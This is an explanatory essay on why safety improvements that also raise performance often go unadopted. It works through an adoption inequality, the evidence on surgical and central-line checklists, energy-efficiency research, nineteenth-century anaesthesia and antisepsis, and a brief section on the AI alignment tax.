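# Why safety improvements that also raise performance often go unadopted

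## What it means for an improvement to be both safer and better

Most safety measures have a drawback, such as a guard that slows a machine down or an inspection that takes an hour out of the day. But some reduce the number of people hurt and also make the work cheaper, faster or better, so an organisation ought to want them even if it cared nothing for safety. Many of these still spread slowly, and some barely spread at all. The known cases come from surgery, cars, railways and software, and lately from training artificial intelligence (AI).

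It seems odd that a change that is both safer and profitable would need a push. Energy economists have argued about a similar problem for decades. *Thinking about the energy efficiency gap*, an article in Resources magazine, describes it as the apparent failure of consumers and businesses to adopt energy-saving technologies that make sense on their own private costs and benefits. In *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, Allcott and Greenstone (2012) cite a 2009 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that $520 billion of upfront investment would save the United States more than $1.2 trillion in energy. Their own review of the evidence finds that some people do miss profitable savings, but that the missed savings are substantially smaller than engineering calculations suggest. Likewise, when a safety measure that is said to pay for itself goes unadopted, the simplest explanation is that the promised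 savings don't exist.

### Safer and better for whom

A dominant improvement is a change that makes an activity safer and also no worse, usually better, on cost, speed or quality. For example, an imaginary metal-stamping plant has four serious injuries a year, and each press makes 100 parts an hour. A new guard that halves the injuries but slows each press to 95 parts an hour is not a dominant improvement, because the plant gives up output for safety. A new way of feeding in the metal that halves the injuries and raises output to 101 parts an hour is a dominant improvement.

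The chart compares the plant running the old method with the plant running the new one, but leaves out the transition and the people involved. A change can be better for society, because total gains exceed total costs, and still be a poor deal for the firm, which pays for the change and receives only part of the benefit. The whole benefit is the social gain, and the part that goes to whoever decides is the private gain. The press operator's gains and losses are different again. An operator who has to unlearn ten years of habit may lose pay for a few months if the plant pays by the piece.

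Figures from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, give a rough idea of how far the firm's account and society's can differ. According to HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025), injuries at work and new cases of work-related illness cost Great Britain £22.9 billion in 2023/24. Individuals bore £13.4 billion of that, nearly all of it lost quality of life and lost life, to which HSE attaches a money value. Government bore £5.2 billion, mostly in benefits and missing taxes. Employers bore £4.3 billion, chiefly sick pay, disrupted production and insurance premiums. (The total for the following year is higher, £24.6 billion, as Ingham (2026), in *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*, reports.)

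Employers as a group save about 19 pence for each pound of harm they prevent. A single firm may save less, because £1.6 billion of the employers' bill is insurance premiums, and a firm's premium may not fall in proportion to improvements in its safety record. HSE also leaves out illnesses such as cancer that appear decades later, when the worker may have left.

Economists speak of a split incentive when one party does the extra work and another receives the benefit. The standard energy example is the landlord. An owner may know how efficient a house is but, as Allcott and Greenstone note, have no cheap way of conveying it to a buyer or tenant, so better insulation does not reliably earn a higher price. The press operator's own fingers are at risk, whereas a surgeon or programmer who takes extra care mostly protects somebody else.

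### The adoption inequality

Allcott and Greenstone set out the buyer's decision in one line, and it carries over to safety with little change. In their model somebody chooses between an ordinary air conditioner, say, and an efficient one that costs *c* more. The buyer picks the efficient one if

γ × (discounted energy savings) − ξ > c

where ξ is any drawback that the analyst has not measured, and γ is the weight that the buyer actually gives to the savings. A fully informed and attentive buyer has γ = 1. A buyer who half-ignores the running costs has γ = 0.5, and will pass over some purchases that would have paid.

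A safety improvement brings two kinds of gain, and only part of each reaches the person or firm that decides. The decider adopts now if

γ(aP + bS) > K + W

P is the performance gain and S the safety gain, net of any hidden drawbacks and summed over the years in today's money. The decider receives a fraction a of P and a fraction b of S, so the private gain is aP + bS, and γ is again the weight the decider gives it. K, the switching cost, is the one-time cost of moving from the old method to the new one, including retraining and lost output. W is the value of waiting. The same test applies to society as a whole, with γ, a and b all equal to 1.

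W arises because, as Hall and Khan (2003) point out in *Adoption of New Technology*, the choice at any moment is between adopting now and deferring the decision. The gains arrive year by year, while most of the costs come at the start and can't be recovered. A firm that waits a year gives up that year's gain, but it may learn in the meantime that the method disappoints, in which case it saves all of K. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied an irreversible project whose benefits and costs both fluctuate. They found that, for reasonable parameter values, the investor does best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs, which means W is as large as K.

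HSE puts the yearly cost of injuries that keep someone off work for a week or more at £5.7 billion across 128,000 cases, or about £45,000 each. Avoiding two a year at the stamping plant is therefore worth roughly £90,000, and the plant's 19 per cent share of that is £17,000. Suppose the extra 1 per cent of output is worth £100,000 a year, and competition forces the plant to pass half of that on to customers in lower prices. Retraining all 200 workers costs £300,000, or £1,500 each in fees and lost production. The new method lasts ten years, and at a discount rate of 10 per cent, ten yearly payments of £1 are worth £6.14 today.

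| | Everyone together | The plant alone |
|---|---|---|
| Output gain per year | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| Safety gain per year | £90,000 | £17,000 |
| Ten years' gain in today's money | £1,167,000 | £412,000 |
| Switching cost (K) | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Hurdle if W equals K | £600,000 | £600,000 |

The total gain is almost four times the switching cost. The plant's own gain of £412,000 also exceeds that cost, so a manager who had to choose now or never would make the switch. But the manager can wait, and the plant's gain is less than the £600,000 needed under McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb. The manager therefore postpones the decision, and may well do so again next year for the same reason.

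Nobody in this example is ignorant or careless. The result depends on W, which would be smaller for a method with a long record elsewhere. But if the manager discounts the supplier's promises by 30 per cent, which is reasonable given what Allcott and Greenstone found about engineering estimates, then γ is 0.7, the gain looks like £288,000, and the plant refuses even a now-or-never offer.

### Which term each explanation changes

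The gains, P or S, may be smaller than the improvement's advocates believe. If the extra output was a fluke of the trial, the plant's side of the inequality drops to about £104,000 and the refusal was correct. An outsider can't easily rule this out. Allcott and Greenstone stress that an analyst must observe everything a person is trying to achieve before showing that the person is failing to maximise it. There is the same doubt about the gains from surgical checklists, which an operating team reads through together at set points in an operation.

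Real gains can also go unnoticed, which lowers γ. Serious injuries are rare enough that chance can hide a trend. If injuries occur independently, a plant that averages four serious ones a year will have two or fewer in nearly one year out of four without changing anything, so a single good year with the new method is weak evidence that it is safer.

When the gains go to other people, a and b are small. This accounts for most of the plant's shortfall in the table. If the plant bore the full cost of its injuries, its side would come to £860,000 and it would adopt the improvement at once.

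K grows with the installed base, meaning the equipment, code or habits already built around the old method. Hall and Khan, drawing on work by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, note that older and larger firms may find a new technology relatively expensive to adopt because they have invested so much skill and capital in the old one. In the example, halving the retraining bill would change the decision, since W shrinks along with K and the hurdle falls to £300,000.

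Competition can make switching costs worse. In a theoretical model by Pérez and Ponce (2013), a firm that adopts a new technology is at a disadvantage while it learns to use it, and a rival may win the buyers it needed in order to learn. The firm can then turn down even a Pareto-superior technology, one that would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. There is evidence that worries about future demand hold firms back. Hall and Khan describe Susan Helper's 1995 study of American car-parts suppliers' adoption of computer-controlled machine tools. Fewer than half of the firms that stood to gain a good deal in efficiency but lacked a stable customer base adopted the tools.

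Finally, P can depend on what others do. A telephone, for example, is useless until other people have one too. In *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023) study digital payments between individuals, where each user's benefit rises with the number of other users. They show that such a market has more than one equilibrium, since both wide use and very little use can sustain themselves. A coordination failure is a situation like this in which everyone would gain if all switched, but no one gains by switching first.

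The right remedy depends on which term is at fault. Allcott and Greenstone argue that if the only problem is harm to outsiders, the right response is a tax that makes the decider pay for it. If people are badly informed, the right response is to inform them, and subsidies or mandates may be worthwhile where information doesn't fully work. The manager of the plant in the table already knows its injury rates, so a leaflet about them would not help.

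### How to measure adoption

Adoption can look fast or slow depending on whether one counts new equipment or all equipment in use, because old equipment without the improvement stays in service until it is replaced. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) shows this gap for American cars. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared in model year 1995 and was standard on every new vehicle series by model year 2017. In 2023 it was available, as standard or as an option, on only 80 per cent of registered vehicles. The institute expects that share to reach 95 per cent in 2034.

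The gap is wider for automatic emergency braking, which was standard on 78 per cent of new series in model year 2023 but present on only an estimated 28 per cent of registered vehicles that year. Much of this gap exists because old cars are scrapped slowly, so someone who saw only the lower figure might blame carmakers too much.

Neither share measures fidelity, which is how fully people carry out a practice they have nominally adopted. A stamping plant that buys the new feeder but lets the night shift bypass it counts as an adopter in both. Hall and Khan observe that firms rarely abandon a new technology once they have paid for it. That seems right for machines, but a habit can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it.

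Hall and Khan write that the number of users of almost any invention typically follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Washing machines, for example, also spread slowly. A slow start is therefore weak evidence of any special resistance to safety, and a case is puzzling only if the improvement spreads more slowly than its gains and costs would lead one to expect.

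### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance lost or extra resources used in making an AI system safe. It is negative when the safer method also performs better.

Researchers measure the alignment tax in more than one way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures it as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines it as the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target. The wiki entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, also counts developers' time and extra computing power.

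The size of the alignment tax matters because developers choose whether to accept it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that a higher tax gives them a stronger incentive to skip it and proceed unsafely. Conversely, according to the LessWrong entry, if safety doesn't reduce performance, there is no reason to deploy a system without it. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 LessWrong post, goes further, to methods that would raise capability so clearly that they become "competitively necessary" for anyone building the most advanced systems. Developers would then adopt safe methods out of self-interest. One of the post's early examples is process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, whereas the usual method judges only the final answer.

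As with the stamping plant, a negative tax on test scores settles only part of the inequality. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) accounts for some of the rest by counting both any loss of capability and the complexity of implementing a technique, which belongs under K. A commenter on the 2024 post objected that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to get the same gain in capability, money spent on the safe method is still a cost, even if the method performs well. The reply was that some safety techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. That is possible, but it is a much stronger requirement than beating the old method. The stamping plant would face the same requirement if it could spend the £300,000 on a faster press instead.

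## Was the improvement real? The evidence on medical checklists

The simplest explanation for why such improvements go unadopted is that the gains are smaller than claimed. Surgical checklists are a good test of this because researchers have measured their gains many times. A checklist costs almost nothing, and in the first large study of one, deaths fell by about half. Yet recent video recordings show operating teams skipping about half the items. Either the teams are missing a large benefit or the benefit was never that large. The evidence favours the second explanation for deaths but is less clear for complications.

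### Nineteen items and three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The operating team confirms its 19 items aloud at three points. At "sign in", before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the place on the body. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy blood loss, and make sure the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. At "time out", before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each go over what might go wrong. They also confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At "sign out", before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that no needle or sponge is missing and that any specimen is labelled with the right name, and the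 team discusses the patient's recovery.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Toronto, Seattle, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then followed 3,955 more. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The surgeon Atul Gawande, the paper's senior author, said "there should be no time wasted" in introducing checklists (Harvard Gazette, *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third*, 2009). Four countries had already set up national programmes.

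The 2009 paper gives no confidence intervals, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Fewer than 60 patients died before the checklist was introduced and about 30 after, so the true death rate could have fallen by anything from about a fifth to two-thirds. The study's design is a bigger problem. It had no comparison hospitals, so the measured fall includes the effect of anything else that improved in those months. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this, and found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result. But staff at every hospital still knew they were in a safety study, which may have made them more careful (the Hawthorne effect).

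The results for individual hospitals are also mixed evidence. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic precautions, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. At one hospital in a rich country, teams took all six for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Teams may have worked together better, but nobody could measure how well they held their briefings, and the drop could also have been luck. The improvement at one of the poorer hospitals is easier to explain. The share of patients who got their antibiotics properly rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent.

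### The Ontario result

In July 2010 the government of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all had one by that September. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared three months of operations from before the checklist with three months from after it, leaving out the three months on either side of its introduction. The comparison covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after.

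The death rate went from 0.71 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.76) to 0.65 per cent (0.60 to 0.70). Complications went from 3.86 per cent (3.76 to 3.96) to 3.82 per cent (3.71 to 3.92). Neither change was statistically significant.

In Ontario, after adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The data therefore fit anything from a fall of a fifth to a small rise. They rule out a halving of deaths, at least with the checklist as it was used there, but not a fall of 10 per cent, which would be well worth having.

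The study is also a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and its complication figures come from administrative records, which are less reliable than following patients directly. About 60 per cent of the operations were day cases, in which hardly anyone dies. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, a relative drop of about 8 per cent, which is close to the figure for all patients.

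### Did the checklist fail, or did teams not use it?

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes him as saying that the checklist probably failed because it "was not actually used". Ontario's hospitals self-reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations, but Leape pointed to an observational study in Britain that found 55 per cent compliance with the checks before surgery and 9 per cent with those after it.

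This explanation requires a low rate of real use, which can be estimated. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47 per cent, as in 2009, whenever a team really uses it, and does nothing otherwise, then Ontario's fall in deaths of about 8.5 per cent implies that teams really used it in about 18 per cent of operations. If the true fall was 20 per cent, at the favourable end of the interval, the figure is 43 per cent. Use that low isn't absurd, given the British numbers.

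But the hospitals in the 2009 study also followed the checklist inconsistently. After they introduced it, their teams took all six basic precautions for only 57 per cent of patients. If such patchy use was enough to halve deaths there, Ontario's teams must have barely used the checklist. Leape also doubted that any effect would show within three months. That objection applies to the 2009 study too, because Haynes and colleagues began collecting their "after" data in the first week of use.

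*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, published in the BMJ in 2019, presents both sides of the debate. David Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick find it implausible that a few spoken checks, most of which modern hospitals already required, could prevent half of all deaths after surgery. They call the checklist's reputation "a triumph of selection bias over rigorous implementation science". Alex Haynes and Gawande reply that the checklist works when hospitals introduce it properly. In South Carolina, for example, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 per cent at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, and did not fall at the others.

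Selection bias is a serious problem for this kind of evidence. At a Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had far lower odds of dying than patients had before its introduction (an odds ratio of 0.23), while patients whose teams skipped it had higher odds (1.57). But teams skip checklists when they are in a hurry, so the difference may partly reflect the danger those patients were already in. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38 per cent of emergency operations. The South Carolina comparison has a milder form of the same problem, since hospitals that finish a voluntary safety programme are probably better at improving things in general.

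Haynes and Gawande concede that studies like these may pick out the teams that are able to improve, but they answer that motivated teams still need a tool. They also cite Scotland, where the health service introduced the checklist in 2008 as part of a wider safety programme. According to healthandcare.scot's *Deaths after surgery fall across Scotland* (2019), the death rate fell from 0.76 to 0.46 per 100 procedures in data from 2000 to 2014. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such fall, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation. But the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

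The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If the checklist works only with coaching and a willing team, the improvement is real but more expensive than its advocates first suggested. K in the adoption inequality is then the cost of retraining every surgical team in the hospital, and printing the checklist is a small part of it.

### What the cameras show

Some hospitals now film their operating rooms, so researchers need not rely on what teams report. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the electronic records. The records showed 89 per cent of checklist items as done, but teams completed 47 per cent on the recordings. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, found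 a similar gap for the time-out in 212 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian centre, with 95.5 per cent of items reported and 46.8 per cent observed.

The Danish figure probably understates how much checking went on, because an item counted only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. A nurse's silent look at the oximeter, for example, did not count. On the other hand, the staff had all agreed to be filmed, so they were presumably more careful than usual.

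In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the Belgian study, Turley and Brindle (2026) discuss the possibility that the habit of using the checklist has decayed into ticking boxes for administrators. Hospitals would then have adopted the checklist in name without using it as intended. A mandate like Ontario's may encourage this, because hospitals have to publish the number of ticks but nobody audits the conversation. Judged by the number of hospitals that have adopted it, the checklist would be among the fastest-spreading safety measures in medicine. Britain's National Health Service launched a nationwide programme within weeks of the 2009 paper.

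Even a small benefit would justify doing the checklist properly. The three pauses in the Danish operations took about three minutes in total. If Ontario's fall of 0.06 percentage points was real and the checklist caused it, the checklist prevented about one death in every 1,700 operations and took about 90 hours of operating room time to do so. Doing every item might take twice as long, but that would still be very little time for each life saved.

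### The randomised trials

A fairer test needs a randomly chosen comparison group. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran such a test in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another, a few weeks apart, in random order. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, some groups have switched while others have not, so a general trend should show up in both.

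Complications fell from 19.9 per cent of operations to 12.4 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Patients went home 0.8 days sooner on average and operations took no longer, so the checklist looks like a dominant improvement in these two hospitals. The table compares the three main studies. The intervals for the first two are approximations calculated from the published rates, and a negative number means a rise.

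| | Fall in deaths, percentage points (95% interval) | Fall in complications, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, before and after | 0.7 (0.2 to 1.2) | 4.0 (2.7 to 5.3) |
| Ontario, before and after | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.1 to 0.2) |
| Norway, random order | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.3) | 7.5 (5.5 to 9.5) |

Urbach and Dimick object that the Norwegian trial left out patients whose teams did not follow the checklist. That is true of its headline figure, 11.5 per cent, but the 12.4 per cent figure includes them. Orthopaedics was among the first specialties to adopt the checklist, and its patients had fewer complications than those in most other specialties. It accounted for 33 per cent of operations before the checklist and 55 per cent of those with the full checklist, so some of the unadjusted fall in complications may come from the changing mix of patients.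 Haugen and colleagues did adjust for specialty and still found a large effect, but that analysis excludes the 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of the checklist, so no single figure in the paper deals with both problems.

Few other trials exist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies and found only one more randomised trial, of 700 patients having abdominal surgery in India. In that trial, 5.7 per cent of patients died with the checklist and 10 per cent without it, though the overall complication rate did not differ significantly. The complication rate fell significantly in ten of the 20 reviewed studies that measured it.

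Poor adherence can't fully explain the disappointing results in this field. *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low-and middle-income countries* (Phelan, Agbeko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 trials of various measures meant to prevent deaths after surgery. Adherence was generally above 90 per cent, but only four trials found a significant reduction in deaths.

### Central lines in Michigan and England

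The other famous medical checklist concerns central lines, which are tubes that doctors place in a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause dangerous, expensive infections. In Michigan, intensive care units adopted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and the doctor with sterile drapes and gowns, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing lines the patient no longer needs. Staff used a checklist to make sure doctors followed these practices.

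Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported the results from 103 units in 2006, in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The programme seems to have paid for itself as well. In *The Business Case for Quality*, a 2011 study of six of the hospitals, Hugh Waters and colleagues put its cost at $3,375 for each infection avoided, while estimates of the cost of treating one ranged from about $12,000 to $56,000. (Whether the hospital keeps that saving is another matter.)

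England then tried to repeat this with a programme called Matching Michigan, and Julian Bion and colleagues reported the results in a 2013 paper of the same name. The infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days. Researchers running a simple before-and-after study would have credited the programme with that fall. But the units had joined in four groups at different times, and infections were already falling before each group had its training and did not fall faster afterwards. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care fell in parallel, which the programme could hardly have caused. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend.

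The Michigan practices probably do prevent infections, despite the English result. Jill Marsteller and colleagues tested a similar programme in 45 American intensive care units, randomly choosing which would start first, and published the results in 2012. The infection rate fell from 4.48 to 1.33 in the early group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the units still waiting. The programme probably had little to add in England because hospitals there had been under pressure to reduce infections for years, and units that already followed most of the five practices had little to gain from a campaign to promote them.

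### The same objection in energy economics

The debate about energy efficiency centers on the same question. When a homeowner turns down insulation that an engineer says will pay for itself, at least three things besides a mistake could explain the decision.

One is hidden costs, the ξ in Allcott and Greenstone's inequality. Insulating a loft means clearing it out, taking a day off work and having strangers in the house, and the engineer's calculation leaves all of this out. The surgical checklist has hidden costs too. The Danish teams rarely went through the sign-in in one go because people were still setting up equipment, and stopping everyone at once would interrupt that work. Urbach and Dimick also describe a profession tired of new safety measures, many of which have little evidence behind them.

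The benefit also varies between users. Suppose an efficient air conditioner costs £100 more and saves 10p for every hour of use over five summers. Someone who runs it for 300 hours a summer saves £150 and should buy it. But if half of all buyers run theirs for 500 hours and half for 100, the average is still 300, yet the second half would save only £50 each and are right to refuse. Hospitals seem to differ similarly. In de Jager and colleagues' review, three-quarters of the studies in developing countries found a significant fall in deaths, but none of those in developed countries did. A hospital where nearly everyone already gets an oximeter and timely antibiotics has little to gain from a checklist, just as someone who hardly uses an air conditioner has little to gain from an efficient one.

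Finally, the engineer may be wrong about the savings. Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram tested this in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018), a field experiment with about 30,000 households in Michigan. A government programme offered low-income families free insulation and other improvements. The researchers chose some households at random and urged them to apply, with visits, phone calls and help with the paperwork. Because they chose these households at random, any difference in energy use between the two groups must come from the extra homes that took part.

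The work cost about twice as much as the energy it saved, and the engineering model had predicted more than three times the actual savings. The researchers found no sign that people had turned up the heating enough to make their insulated homes significantly warmer, a common excuse for such shortfalls. Under 1 per cent of the households that the researchers had not tried to recruit took part, and only about 6 per cent of those they had. The work was free, so its price can't have put people off. They may have disliked the forms and the disruption, or not believed the offer.

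Multiplying the effect from eight hospitals by the number of operations in the world is the surgical equivalent of the engineering model. The WHO estimated that its checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Such an extrapolation assumes that the average hospital resembles the pilot hospitals, each of which had a local leader, a full-time data collector and supportive management.

### Telling a stalled idea from an oversold one

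A low rate of use doesn't show whether people are neglecting a good idea or sensibly ignoring a bad one. The easiest way to help tell the difference is to look at an outcome that the improvement could not have affected. If that outcome improves just as much as the targeted one, as it did in England, something else is probably responsible. Another way is to introduce the improvement in stages, which can be done in random order. This takes little more effort, since a large organisation rarely changes everything on one day anyway.

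If a checklist's defenders blame poor results on people not using it properly, researchers should test that claim by randomly assigning support. They could give coaching to half the hospitals, then compare all the patients in each half, however their teams used the checklist. If coached teams use the checklist more faithfully but outcomes don't improve, its benefits were overstated. *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* describes a redesign and relaunch at two academic hospitals, after which teams completed more items and there were early signs of fewer serious complications. That is encouraging, but it needs a randomised comparison. Comparing patients whose teams finished the checklist with patients whose teams didn't is no substitute, for the reason seen in the Dutch figures.

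A promised effect should also be no bigger than its parts can explain. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that halving deaths exceeds the combined effect of all the items on the checklist, and that earlier research had put the share of surgical deaths that could be prevented far below half. Someone could have made this objection in 2009, before any hospital had spent money on the checklist. The central-line practices pass this test more easily because each acts directly on how bacteria get into the blood.

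The behavior of experienced users is also evidence of whether a method is better, since people who have tried a faster method rarely go back to a slower one. Rennie and colleagues found that more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out and less likely to complete it. This is awkward for the checklist's supporters, but experience teaches users more about a method's speed than about its safety. A press operator would know within a week that a new feeder was slower, whereas a surgeon sees too few deaths to notice whether a checklist has prevented one.

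## Benefits that the decision-maker cannot see

A safety improvement can work well and still look useless to the person using it. When a checklist prevents a death, the patient goes home, as nearly all patients would have without the checklist. An unnoticed gain lowers γ in the adoption inequality, however large the gain is.

### How many operations it takes to notice

Suppose a surgeon wants to check whether the checklist cuts deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, as in the 2009 study of eight hospitals, by counting deaths before and after adopting it. The number of operations needed in each period is roughly

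n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates before and after. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, counting apparent rises as well as falls. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.01478 + 0.00794) / 0.000049 ≈ 3,640

If the surgeon does 300 operations a year (an assumed figure, since caseloads vary a lot), the comparison would take 12 years without the checklist and 12 years with it. So much else about surgery would change in that time that the result would mean little.

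A surgeon who looks at shorter periods will mostly see random variation. With 300 operations a year, a surgeon would expect 4.5 deaths a year without the checklist and 2.4 with it. Yet about 27 per cent of such surgeons would see at least as many deaths in their first year with the checklist as in the year before, even though it nearly halves the expected number.

The table applies the formula to other cases.

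| Change to detect | Operations needed in each period | Years for one surgeon, each period |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1.5 to 0.8 per cent | 3,640 | 12 |
| The same fall with deaths ten times rarer | 36,800 | 123 |
| Deaths in Ontario, 0.71 to 0.65 per cent | 294,000 | 980 |
| Complications in the eight hospitals, 11 to 7 per cent | 800 | 2.7 |

The Ontario study had fewer than 110,000 operations in each period, so even three months of data from a whole province were too few to reliably detect a fall that small. The second row shows that as an activity becomes safer and its accidents rarer, it takes longer to find out whether the next precaution works.

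Harm can go unseen because it is rare, or because it appears after the person who could have prevented it has stopped watching. *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) describes a nurse in a rural hospital in north India who had wrapped a newborn separately from its mother. Holding the baby against the mother's skin costs nothing and cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. The nurse had learned this in a class. But a baby who is a few degrees too cold just looks sleepy, and the mother usually takes it home by the next morning, before any infection shows. Even the youngest nurses there had handled more than a thousand births, but that experience couldn't have taught them what happened to the babies afterwards.

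Paying people for good results has the same problem. Gawande considers a bonus for every baby who survives its first week, and asks how to divide it among the health worker who saw the mother during pregnancy, the birth attendants on two shifts, the doctor, and the pharmacist who stocked the antibiotic.

### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

Gawande's main example contrasts two nineteenth-century inventions. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon cut a tumour from his jaw. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and surgeons in almost every European capital were using it by February. Within seven years nearly every hospital in Britain and America had adopted anaesthesia.

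Joseph Lister published his antiseptic method in 1867. At the time, infection killed as many as half of the patients who had major operations, and Lister greatly reduced it by cleaning hands, instruments and wounds with carbolic acid. Yet his recommendations took a generation to become routine. Two decades after he published them, surgeons at one Massachusetts hospital soaked their instruments in the acid but barely washed their hands, and they operated in coats stiff with old blood.

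Gawande argues that the usual explanations don't account for why surgeons adopted anaesthesia faster than antisepsis. Both would have attracted paying patients, and both conflicted with what surgeons believed. Ether was no easier to use, since the inhalers needed constant adjustment, and surgeons accepted chloroform even though it killed people when the dose was wrong. He thinks two differences mattered. Surgeons could see anaesthesia stop pain at once, but they couldn't see germs, which did their damage days later. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's own work calmer, while carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands.

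A comparison of only two inventions cannot show how much each difference between them affected the speed of adoption. Surgeons might have adopted antisepsis quickly, even without seeing germs, if they had found it as pleasant as anaesthesia.

Historians also disagree about how slowly surgeons adopted antisepsis. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, write that surgeons accepted Lister's procedure rather promptly. Accounts of slow and prompt adoption may describe different things, because a surgeon who soaked the instruments but skipped the handwashing had accepted Lister's idea without fully carrying it out.

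The effect was also large, which counts against invisibility as a complete explanation. Lynøe and colleagues calculate that Lister's comparison of death rates, published in 1870, was statistically significant (p = 0.005) with only 75 operations. A surgeon could have collected that many cases in a reasonable time, so the deaths were common enough to learn from. Connecting a particular death with a particular lapse was harder, because a surgeon who skipped handwashing saw nothing go wrong that day.

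### Semmelweis and the recorded deaths

Hidden benefits are only part of the problem, since improvements can go unadopted even when the records are good. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, had excellent records. The hospital had two maternity clinics and assigned women to them by the day they arrived, so the patients were much alike. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, staffed the first clinic, and midwives staffed the second. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* (Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, 2025) reports that 11.4 per cent of patients died in the first clinic in 1846 and 2.7 per cent in the second.

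In 1847 a pathologist at the hospital died after being cut during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something from the corpses on their hands, and made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, the first full year of washing, the mothers' death rate was 1.3 per cent in both clinics. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) report in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* that newborn deaths also fell, from 7.6 per cent in the six years before handwashing to 4.2 per cent in 1848 in the first clinic, and from 3.8 to 3.2 per cent in the second.

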